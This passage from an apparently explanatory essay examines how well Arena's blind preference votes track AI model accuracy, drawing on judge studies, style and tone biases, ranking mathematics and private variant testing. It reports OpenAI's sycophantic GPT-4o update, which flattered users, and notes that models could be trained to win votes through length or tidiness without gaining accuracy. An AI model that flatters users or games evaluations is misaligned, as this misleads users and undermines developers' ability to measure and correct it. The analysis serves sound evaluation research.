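Cebrian and colleagues also compared their top 20 benchmarks with the core tests in HELM, a well-known evaluation suite from Stanford, and found only three in common. They explain that their index reflects where attention currently goes, whereas HELM aims for broad coverage. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the index measures attention, so "authority" is a misleading name for it.

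### Why a blind vote is not an attention count

Even if someone established exactly how well attention measures the quality of AI models, the result would not apply to Arena, because an Arena vote differs from a like or a tweet in three ways.

Who decides what people see matters most, because an attention count depends on how many people come across something as well as on what they think of it. Suppose a million people hear about model A and 1% of them like it, while 20,000 people hear about model B and 10% of them like it. A gets 10,000 likes and B gets 2,000, although people who heard about B were ten times as likely to like it. Popular models then become easier to find, which brings them still more likes.

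Arena picks the two models in each comparison, and its ranking depends on the share of comparisons a model wins. If B beats A in 60% of their comparisons, B comes out ahead whether there were 500 or 50,000. More comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't raise it. A publicity campaign can triple a paper's Attention Score without bringing it more readers, but a similar campaign would not by itself raise an AI model's share of anonymous votes.

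Voters on Arena also normally compare two answers without being told which models wrote them, although some may recognise a model by its style. By contrast, someone who likes a model on Hugging Face knows who made it and how many others have already liked it. Anonymity removes much of the effect of a company's reputation, which is one of the common causes that make attention to papers so hard to interpret.

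Finally, Arena users vote on which response is better, though they may judge badly or care more about charm than accuracy. People tweet about papers for all sorts of reasons, and a tweet that mocks a paper counts as much as one that praises it. A vote against an answer, by contrast, lowers that model's score.

The closest equivalent for papers would be a website that showed visitors two anonymous articles on a topic of their choice and asked which was better. The result would be closer to peer review by strangers than to an attention count, so scientometricians would want to know how competent the strangers were, not how many tweets the articles had received.

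### Weak attention measures are not evidence against votes

The chain argument also fails in reverse, for the same reasons. Tweets follow citations weakly, and likes follow performance weakly, but neither finding shows that the public's votes are unlikely to be worth much. The findings about tweets concern papers, and the findings about likes concern a measure that mixes exposure, reputation and approval. Blind voting removes or reduces exposure and reputation.

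The weak correlation between attention and performance would be evidence against votes only if votes followed attention very closely on the same set of AI models. For example, if attention correlated with performance at 0.27, the highest figure that Kadasi and colleagues found, and with votes at 0.9, the correlation between votes and performance would have to lie between −0.18 and 0.66. But establishing this would require measuring all three on the same models, and a researcher with those measurements could correlate votes with performance directly.

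## How closely preference rankings match accuracy

When every question has a known answer, researchers can check directly whether comparisons between answers show which AI models are most accurate. They rank the models by the share of questions each gets right, rank them again from the comparisons alone, and measure how closely the two rankings agree. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) did this for five benchmarks, with language models in place of human voters.

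### Recovering an accuracy ranking from comparisons

MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, Big-Bench Hard (BBH) has various reasoning tasks, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as odd-one-out questions.

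Each model answered the questions. A judge model then saw two answers to the same question, without the answer key, and had to pick the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these choices, much as Arena does with votes, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. The table gives the results for their main judge, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

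| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Comparisons (approx.) | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 492 | 30,000 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 126 | 5,000 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 1,318 | 100,000 | 7.4% |
| BBH | 13 | 4,583 | 115,000 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 500 | 10,000 | 20% |

Spearman's rho was above 0.9 on the first four benchmarks. It must be lower on SimpleQA, because rho cannot exceed about 0.87 when a fifth of the pairs among 11 models are in the wrong order.

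The judge can answer only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so it was mostly comparing claims it could not check. When Remeli and Hardt had the same judge mark each answer separately as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Having the judge compare answers instead roughly halved that error. A likely reason is that a judge can identify the more plausible of two answers even when it cannot determine how plausible an answer must be to count as correct.

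Comparison isn't always better. On the other four benchmarks, the same judge scored slightly higher when it marked answers separately (a tau of 0.87 to 0.91, against 0.82 to 0.88). Other weak judges did far worse on SimpleQA. Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b-it, which can answer 4.5% and 9.6% of the questions, produced comparison rankings with taus of only 0.16 and 0.24. OpenAI's o3, which can answer 59%, reached 0.82. So judges that can answer few of the questions sometimes recover an accuracy ranking, but not reliably.

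### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness could not decide the outcome. When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from these comparisons alone, the average tau was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. Even when both answers were right, the judge tended to pick the one from the more accurate model.

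Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo. After giving their final answer, some models repeat it, or invent a new question and answer that too. Less accurate models do this more often. On BBH, echo appeared in 65% of all answers, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of those from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

An experiment tested whether echo itself affected the judge by taking 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo and adding three repetitions of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, picked the first answer 65% of the time without the repetitions, 29% when the first answer had them, and 81% when the second did. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the repetitions had no detectable effect, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

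The judge was therefore relying on tidiness, which happened to be more common in the more accurate models. This makes the overall agreement somewhat less reassuring, because a developer could train a model to stop on time, which would win it more comparisons without making it more accurate. Tidiness is also of little use for ranking leading models if none of them echo.

Remeli and Hardt tested for more familiar biases by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

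P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w·x))

Here x describes how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and w is the weight of each feature, estimated from the judge's choices. The strengths a and b then reflect only what style does not explain. A similar correction accounts for judges that favour models from their own company. Both corrections changed the agreement with accuracy only slightly. The judges may still have been biased, since a preference for long answers does not change the ranking if all models write answers of similar length or if the more accurate models write longer ones.

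### How human voters differ from the judges

The judges had to say which answer was more likely to be correct, while Arena users say which one is better. Many Arena users' questions have no correct answer. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own small blind-voting site and used a language model to sort visitors' questions. Facts, mathematics, puzzles and coding made up about 41% of the questions it could sort, and most of the rest were requests for analysis, explanation, advice or writing. The result from the five benchmarks applies most directly to the first group.

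Remeli and Hardt also removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, which made the models easier to rank. Restoring the removed models for GSM8K increased the number of models from 27 to 41 but lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

User votes can recover an accuracy ranking only if voters respond to accuracy. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tested whether they do, using 128,317 Arena comparisons of 105 models from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much each property of an answer changed its chance of winning. Accuracy had the largest effect. All else equal, an average user would choose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 about 73% of the time.

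Small differences near the top of the scale mattered much less. A perfect answer would beat an answer scoring 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time. So voters punish serious errors but often miss or forgive minor ones. A model, rather than experts, scored accuracy, so some of this apparent tolerance may be due to scoring errors.

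Fradkin and colleagues then asked whether models with better benchmark results won more votes than the accuracy and style of their answers would predict. Ten extra points on an index averaging up to seven benchmarks went with a win rate of about 53%, or roughly 21 points on Arena's scale, again with everything else equal. This understates the full relationship between votes and benchmarks, because the accuracy scores already account for the votes that stronger models win by giving more accurate answers. In a simpler version of the analysis, the link between votes and the benchmark index fell by about half once the properties of the answers were included.

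The correlation of 0.66 in the same paper is between the benchmark index and a model's average accuracy score. Readers could easily mistake it for the agreement between votes and benchmarks, but it involves no votes.

### Four models and 160 benchmarks

For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid 2,104 people to compare answers from four chat models in Meta's Llama 2 family with answers from GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. The researchers also tested the four Llama 2 models on 160 benchmarks.

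Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, but models with better benchmark results tended to get lower ratings for safety and for their responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers. Ratings for language assistance and open-ended factual questions had little relation to most benchmarks.

Thousands of raters make each model's human score precise, but a correlation across models still has only four data points. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so if people had ranked them at random, about seven of the 160 benchmarks would be expected to match that ranking perfectly. The four models also differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate.

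Schaeffer and colleagues correlated every benchmark with 55 categories of human rating across four models. They found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all 8,800 correlations, and they interpret this as a sign of a few shared abilities. But any table of correlations across four models has at most three dimensions, whatever the models can do, because only three independent differences remain once the average is removed. Schaeffer and colleagues do warn that the small sample limits what their predictions can show about other models.

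### Arena and the benchmarks

Studies that compare Arena's own ranking with benchmarks can use more models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) treated Arena as one of the benchmarks and calculated Kendall's tau between pairs of them for 20 randomly chosen models, using results up to January 2024.

| Compared with Arena | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.87 |
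| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 0.76 |
| BBH | 0.72 |
| AGIEval | 0.66 |
| Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.36 |

The two highest values are for benchmarks on which a language model judges chat answers, a method similar to Arena's. Part of that agreement may therefore come from the shared method, as Campbell and Fiske would expect.

Perlitz and colleagues reject fixed thresholds for good agreement, such as 0.8, and recommend comparing a coefficient with those that other benchmarks reach. By that standard, the agreement between Arena's vote-based ranking and the other six benchmarks was typical. Arena's average tau with them was 0.70, and their averages with the rest of the group were between 0.65 and 0.78.

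The choice of models made a large difference. The tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models included. Agreement was also lower among models that ranked close together, and the top three were almost never in the same order on two benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawing them at random from the whole range, and reporting agreement separately for closely ranked groups.

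In later results, how closely the rankings match still depends on what is compared. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 23 models by how well they judged other models' answers and how well they followed checkable instructions. The combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena's.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. It studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 750 prompts on which a judge model compares each AI model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor. Each of 22 models was tried as the anchor. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rankings agreed with Arena's at an average tau of 0.48, ranging from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. At a tau of 0.48, two rankings order about a quarter of the model pairs differently.

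Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge compare every possible pair of models. The anchor rankings' agreement with the resulting order averaged 0.90, so using an anchor probably explains little of the gap between the judge and the voters. The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compared with each other.

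The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is partly due to the use of different correlation coefficients, since a tau of 0.48 usually corresponds to a rho of about 0.67. The rest probably reflects the choice of models and the test. The lower figure is still a reason to avoid a new version of the chain argument. Judge models can recover accuracy rankings, but their rankings may agree only moderately with those of human voters, so the judges' success doesn't guarantee that human votes track accuracy equally well.

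### Why 0.9 across models is not better than 0.5 across papers

Citations correlate with expert grades at about 0.5 in the fields where they work best. A correlation of 0.9 between comparisons and accuracy does not by itself show that comparisons are a far better measure, because coefficients for AI models would usually be higher than those for papers even if both measures were equally good.

Studies of AI models compare few models, so their correlations are imprecise. For 12 models, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The REF study of citations covered more than 67,000 articles, so its correlations have very little sampling error.

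Each point in a study of AI models is also an average. On GSM8K, a typical model took part in about 7,400 comparisons, whereas a paper has a single citation count that may depend on one lucky mention. The accuracy scores of Fradkin and colleagues show how much averaging helps. Only 9% of the variance in those scores lies between models, and the rest lies between different answers from the same model. If p is the share of variance between models, the reliability of an average over n answers is

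np / (1 + (n − 1)p)

With p = 0.09, a single answer has a reliability of 0.09, but averaging 100 answers raises it to 0.91. Averaging had a similar effect in Costas and colleagues' sample of papers, where mentions looked strongly related to citations in group averages but only weakly related across individual papers.

The main reason may be the spread of quality. Remeli and Hardt started with models ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4, and almost any sensible test would separate those two. The REF articles are much closer in quality, which lowers their correlations.

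To see by how much, suppose the benchmark score x and the vote score y are in standard units and correlate at r. Then

y = rx + e

where e is everything in the votes that the benchmark does not predict, with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only models that are closer together, so that the standard deviation of x shrinks to a fraction k of its old value. The part of y that x predicts shrinks to a variance of k²r², but e stays as large as before. The correlation in the narrower group is therefore

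r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If r is 0.9 and the spread falls to a quarter of its original size, the numerator is 0.225 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.0506), or about 0.49, so the correlation drops to 0.46. It would be 0.72 at half the original spread and 0.20 at a tenth.

The 105 models that Fradkin and colleagues studied have a standard deviation of 14 points on the benchmark index. Someone choosing among a few leading models might be comparing scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, a quarter of that. Even if votes and the index correlated at 0.9 across all 105 models, the correlation among those few would be only about 0.46. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, and it is approximate for rank correlations because the formula applies to Pearson's coefficient.

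Applied in reverse, the formula raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.9 in a group with about 3.6 times the spread. If researchers could add thousands of very weak papers to the REF sample, citations might look as good a measure as model comparisons do. Nobody has graded such a sample, so this is an inference, but it shows why the two coefficients can't be ranked against each other.

### General progress as a common cause

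Votes and benchmarks can also agree because models improve in several ways at once. Even if users voted only for pleasant writing, their ranking would correlate with accuracy, because newer models usually write more pleasantly and make fewer mistakes.

*What is LMArena actually measuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Arena scores have risen roughly linearly over time, and that it is unclear what the site rewards. Sorting models by release date, without reading their answers, would therefore reproduce Arena's ranking to some extent.

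This general improvement appears across benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and summarised most of the results with eight underlying factors.

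Small samples of strong models can exaggerate the overlap. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) paired each of 132 benchmarks with its closest match and found a median correlation of 0.97. Some pairs covered unrelated subjects and were based on only five models, and the strongest model overall was usually ahead on both benchmarks. The paper attributes such correlations to the choice of models rather than to any real similarity between the tests.

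Whether general progress is a problem depends on what the votes are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure general capability, the ranking should follow overall improvement. But a hospital may want the model that makes the fewest medical errors. Votes may correlate highly with a medical benchmark only because large new models do well on both, in which case the votes could be useless for choosing between two such models.

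Researchers can reduce this problem by holding the release date constant. If votes and accuracy correlate at r, and correlate with the date at s and t, the correlation that remains is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

For example, if votes and accuracy correlate at 0.9 and each correlates with release date at 0.85, adjusting for date leaves a correlation of 0.64. If each correlates with date at 0.9, the adjusted correlation is 0.47. These inputs are invented, but they show how much of a high correlation could come from progress alone. The adjustment can also remove too much, because newer models really are more capable, and a ranking should detect that improvement, among other things.

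Maimon and colleagues compared two models with Arena scores of 1,322 and 1,316 and found clearly different profiles across the study's eight factors. Someone who cares about one particular skill could therefore find a large difference between models with similar Arena scores.

### Ten models from one starting point

Huang and colleagues ran a voting site that nearly removes the effect of general progress in AI. Ten AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, each spent up to six days training a copy of the same unfinished NVIDIA model. The resulting models were the same size and nearly the same age, so neither size nor age could explain an agreement between votes and benchmarks.

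Visitors to an AI conference and people online compared the models blind. After filtering, 795 votes counted towards the main ratings. Huang and colleagues measured benchmark progress as the share of the distance that each model covered between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's own finished version:

progress = 100 × (model's score − unfinished score) / (finished score − unfinished score)

They took the median over 12 benchmarks. Progress correlated with the votes at a Spearman's rho of 0.73, or 0.72 after a correction for style. The first figure is almost the same as the one Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. The votes and the benchmarks therefore still agree to some extent when models are the same size and age.

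Correlations with the votes varied widely across benchmarks. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, which uses a language model to grade chat answers, 0.77 for the science benchmark GPQA, and 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. With only ten models, a coefficient must exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the mathematics results are compatible with a modest relationship in either direction.

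In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The correlation between benchmark progress and style-corrected votes fell to 0.30. The true relationship may not have changed, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the first round and −0.4 to 0.8 for the second.

The changes between the rounds are a stricter test because they remove any advantage a model already had. The correlation for these changes was −0.19. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points with voters but only 4 points of benchmark progress, while its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on the benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring program could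 read.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that voters ignore accuracy. Most models barely changed on the benchmarks, so there was little improvement for voters to notice. The ratings were also too imprecise to measure small changes. With about 145 votes per model in the first round, each rating was uncertain by roughly 50 points in either direction, and the median rating gain was only 28 points. Still, a gain of that size would give a developer only weak evidence that the latest training had made a model more accurate.

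## What moves a preference ranking besides correctness

Votes follow accuracy less closely when AI models are similar, and a model can gain many votes while barely improving on benchmarks. So voters must also respond to things other than correctness, including how an answer reads. The ranking also depends on who votes, how Arena combines their votes, and what AI companies do to rank higher.

### Length and formatting

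LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which Arena's users can compare with the ordinary ranking. It adds to the Bradley-Terry model the same four features that Remeli and Hardt later used for model judges: length in tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS takes the relative difference between the two answers,

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

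LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, because readers would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the features are comparable, and the fitting procedure estimates a weight for each feature along with the models' strengths.

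Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one rescaled unit longer, A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, of the votes. This advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

The table gives some of the changes in rank from August 2024.

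| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Across all 20 models LMSYS listed, the ranks before and after the full style correction have a Spearman correlation of about 0.76. Both rankings use the same votes, so adjusting for four countable features of the text is enough to reorder the leading models considerably. Anyone who correlates Arena with a benchmark should therefore state which ranking they used. But for the ten models trained from one starting point, correcting for style hardly changed the correlation with benchmark progress.

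Style control can also remove real differences in quality from a ranking. Suppose voters prefer one model because it explains its reasoning and the explanations are useful. Its answers are longer, so the regression may attribute the votes to length and lower the model's score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning could both improve an answer and lengthen it. Varying length at random while keeping the content the same would separate the two effects, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

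The right weights may also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it returned to the uncorrected Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, a factor outside the text of the answer.

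### Tone and agreement

Correcting a ranking for length and formatting does not correct it for tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort Arena answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them as a joke.

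These win rates aren't adjusted for model strength, so some of the advantage may come from stronger models being more cheerful. The regression does adjust for strength, and its weights for tone ranged from −0.04 to 0.03, while length still had a weight of 0.24. Even so, after the correction for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

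Presentation affects a ranking's validity most when evaluators give it more weight than errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposes rating qualities such as accuracy separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made language models considerably better at judging accuracy but did not significantly improve evaluations by crowds of people.

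But presentation doesn't explain most of what users value. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy had a larger effect on Arena votes than any other property they measured. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled users' demand for language models and attributed 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in the models' intelligence; for coding, the share was 71%. Other factors can still decide the order of models that are about equally capable.

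Agreeing with the user is harder to correct for than a cheerful tone. A model can endorse a user's false belief in a short, calm answer with no bold text, and none of the features above would capture this.

### When users and experts disagreed about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

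Part of that feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added these ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI later said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had conflicting evidence before the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, and it said that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy,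 and it decided to launch.

User approval and expert judgement clearly disagreed in this case, and the company later accepted that the experts had been right. A separate measure of sycophancy would have supplied the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske recommend, because it could have shown that sycophancy was rising along with approval.

The case is only indirect evidence about Arena. The users in the A/B tests were not comparing two anonymous answers side by side, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that Arena's voters would have preferred the update. It is also a single case that became known because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often user approval is misleading. But Arena votes are short-term feedback too, since someone who gets bad advice in a pleasant answer will usually vote before finding out that it was bad.

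### How far individual users disagree with the ranking

OpenAI also conceded in its announcement that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. An overall ranking has the same limitation, and some researchers think it matches hardly anyone's preferences.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked up to 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one. The average Spearman correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the consensus.

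Much of this disagreement could be noise. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, and every comparison involves two models, so a typical user judged each of the 20 models only about six times. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score based on n comparisons is roughly

347 / √n points

With six comparisons, this is about 142 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and a user shares the overall preferences exactly, the reliability of that user's ranking would be 100² / (100² + 142²), or about 0.33. By the usual correction for unreliability, the ranking would correlate with the overall one at about √0.33, or 0.58. For a user with only 25 votes, the expected correlation would be 0.41.

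On these assumptions, the observed 0.43 is about three quarters of the highest value expected. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 150 points, the maximum would rise to 0.73 and more of the gap would have to come from real disagreement. Splitting each user's votes in half and correlating the two rankings would give a better estimate. If the halves agree with each other no better than they agree with the overall ranking, the votes show no sign of a stable personal preference.

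The Bradley-Terry figure is even harder to interpret, although Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that this method captures individual preferences better than Elo does. With so few votes, a model may win all its comparisons, and its best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is then infinite. A model that won its only comparison can therefore rank above one that won nine out of ten. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a model with only one win stays near the middle. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the calculation and not from the users' tastes.

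Comparing large groups avoids most of this noise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall but did less well in some languages. The choice that would do best in its worst language was a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. So groups of users really do differ, even if the rankings of individual users greatly exaggerate the differences.

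### Different electorates with the same results

Arena could not tell how much users disagree from the vote totals for each pair of models alone, even with unlimited votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models and two imaginary groups of users.

In the first group, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. So in any pairing, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes. The second group has ten equal factions with varied rankings, but all of them rank f fourth and each ranks a, b or c first. Haghtalab and colleagues chose these rankings so that the votes on every pair again split 60 to 40 in the same direction.

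The two groups give the Bradley-Terry model the same data, so it ranks the models from a to f for both. If users try the top three, everyone in the second group finds their favourite, but 40% of the first group get only the three models they like least. Correlating the ranking with any benchmark could not reveal this difference, because the ranking is the same for both groups.

To protect such minorities, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability: for a leaderboard's top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to all k of them. In the first group, 40% prefer f to each of the top three, which is more than a third, so the ranking fails. Their experiments with data derived from Arena indicate that Bradley-Terry rankings can also fail this condition. Their alternative method needs several comparisons from each user because it has to learn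 which preferences occur together in the same users.

A model can also beat every other model head to head and still not rank first under the Bradley-Terry model, as Khalaf and colleagues note. As an extreme example, suppose that, in 100 votes per pair, A beats B by 51 to 49, A beats C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 99 to 1. When all pairs have equally many votes, Bradley-Terry orders the models by their total wins. B therefore ranks first with 148 wins to A's 102, although most voters prefer A to B.

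### What happens when voters become harder to please

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues studied models whose versions stayed fixed, and followed 14 pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who votes does not fully explain this. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who first voted in 2023. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle made no difference. Chen and colleagues think people adjust their expectations to general progress in AI. They estimate that the average model of August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was about a fifth at both dates.

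Comparing two answers side by side protects Arena's ranking from most of this drift, because the stronger model's share of the decisive votes held steady. The same drift would badly distort a system that asked for marks out of ten.

The protection may be incomplete if "both are bad" counts as a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes and there are no other ties. Raising the "both are bad" share from 15.5% to 23.3% would then shrink its lead from about 59 points to 54, even though nobody had changed their mind about which model was better. The change in this invented case is nearly as large as the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

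### First place and the odds between related models

When the top models' scores are close, a few votes can determine which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena data set with 57,477 votes, removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

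In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Such upsets affect a Bradley-Terry score unusually strongly, because the force of each vote on the score equals the difference between the actual and predicted result. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score with a force of 0.1 and a loss lowers it with a force of 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins.

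The result is less alarming than it sounds because Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for the most influential votes. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 were also nearly tied, so one could reasonably say that neither was clearly first. Rankings of NBA teams are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes from expert judges. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and larger gaps between them would also make the ranking more stable. In either case, a fragile first place is a reason to treat close models as tied, but it isn't evidence that voters are bad at recognising correct answers.

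Arena's scores can also give the wrong odds when the order is right. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between two scores predicts the votes equally well for all pairs. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

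This is probably because related models give similar answers, so voters focus on the few differences. A model that is slightly better on those points wins more consistently than it would against a model with a completely different style. Related models also tie more often. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19, so its size depends on how ties are counted.

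Correcting the odds hardly changed the leaderboard's order, so it would hardly change a rank correlation with a benchmark either. The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often users will prefer its new version to the old one, because Arena's scores will usually make the two look more evenly matched than they are.

### Private tests before release

Companies have good reason to want a high rank on Arena. People can cast dishonest votes to help a model, and Arena has filtered out users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. But the main dispute is about practices that Arena's rules allow.

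Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena battles and 243 models. They found that large companies tested many unreleased variants under codenames and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. No academic laboratory tested any. Neither side of the dispute is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product when it replied.

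Testing many variants can raise a score through luck alone. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, so a company that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick one with a favourable error. With 10 identical variants, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, and with 50 variants about 2.2.

To show that this happens on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, but this does not answer the criticism, because a company can exploit random differences if it may choose to publish the higher score.

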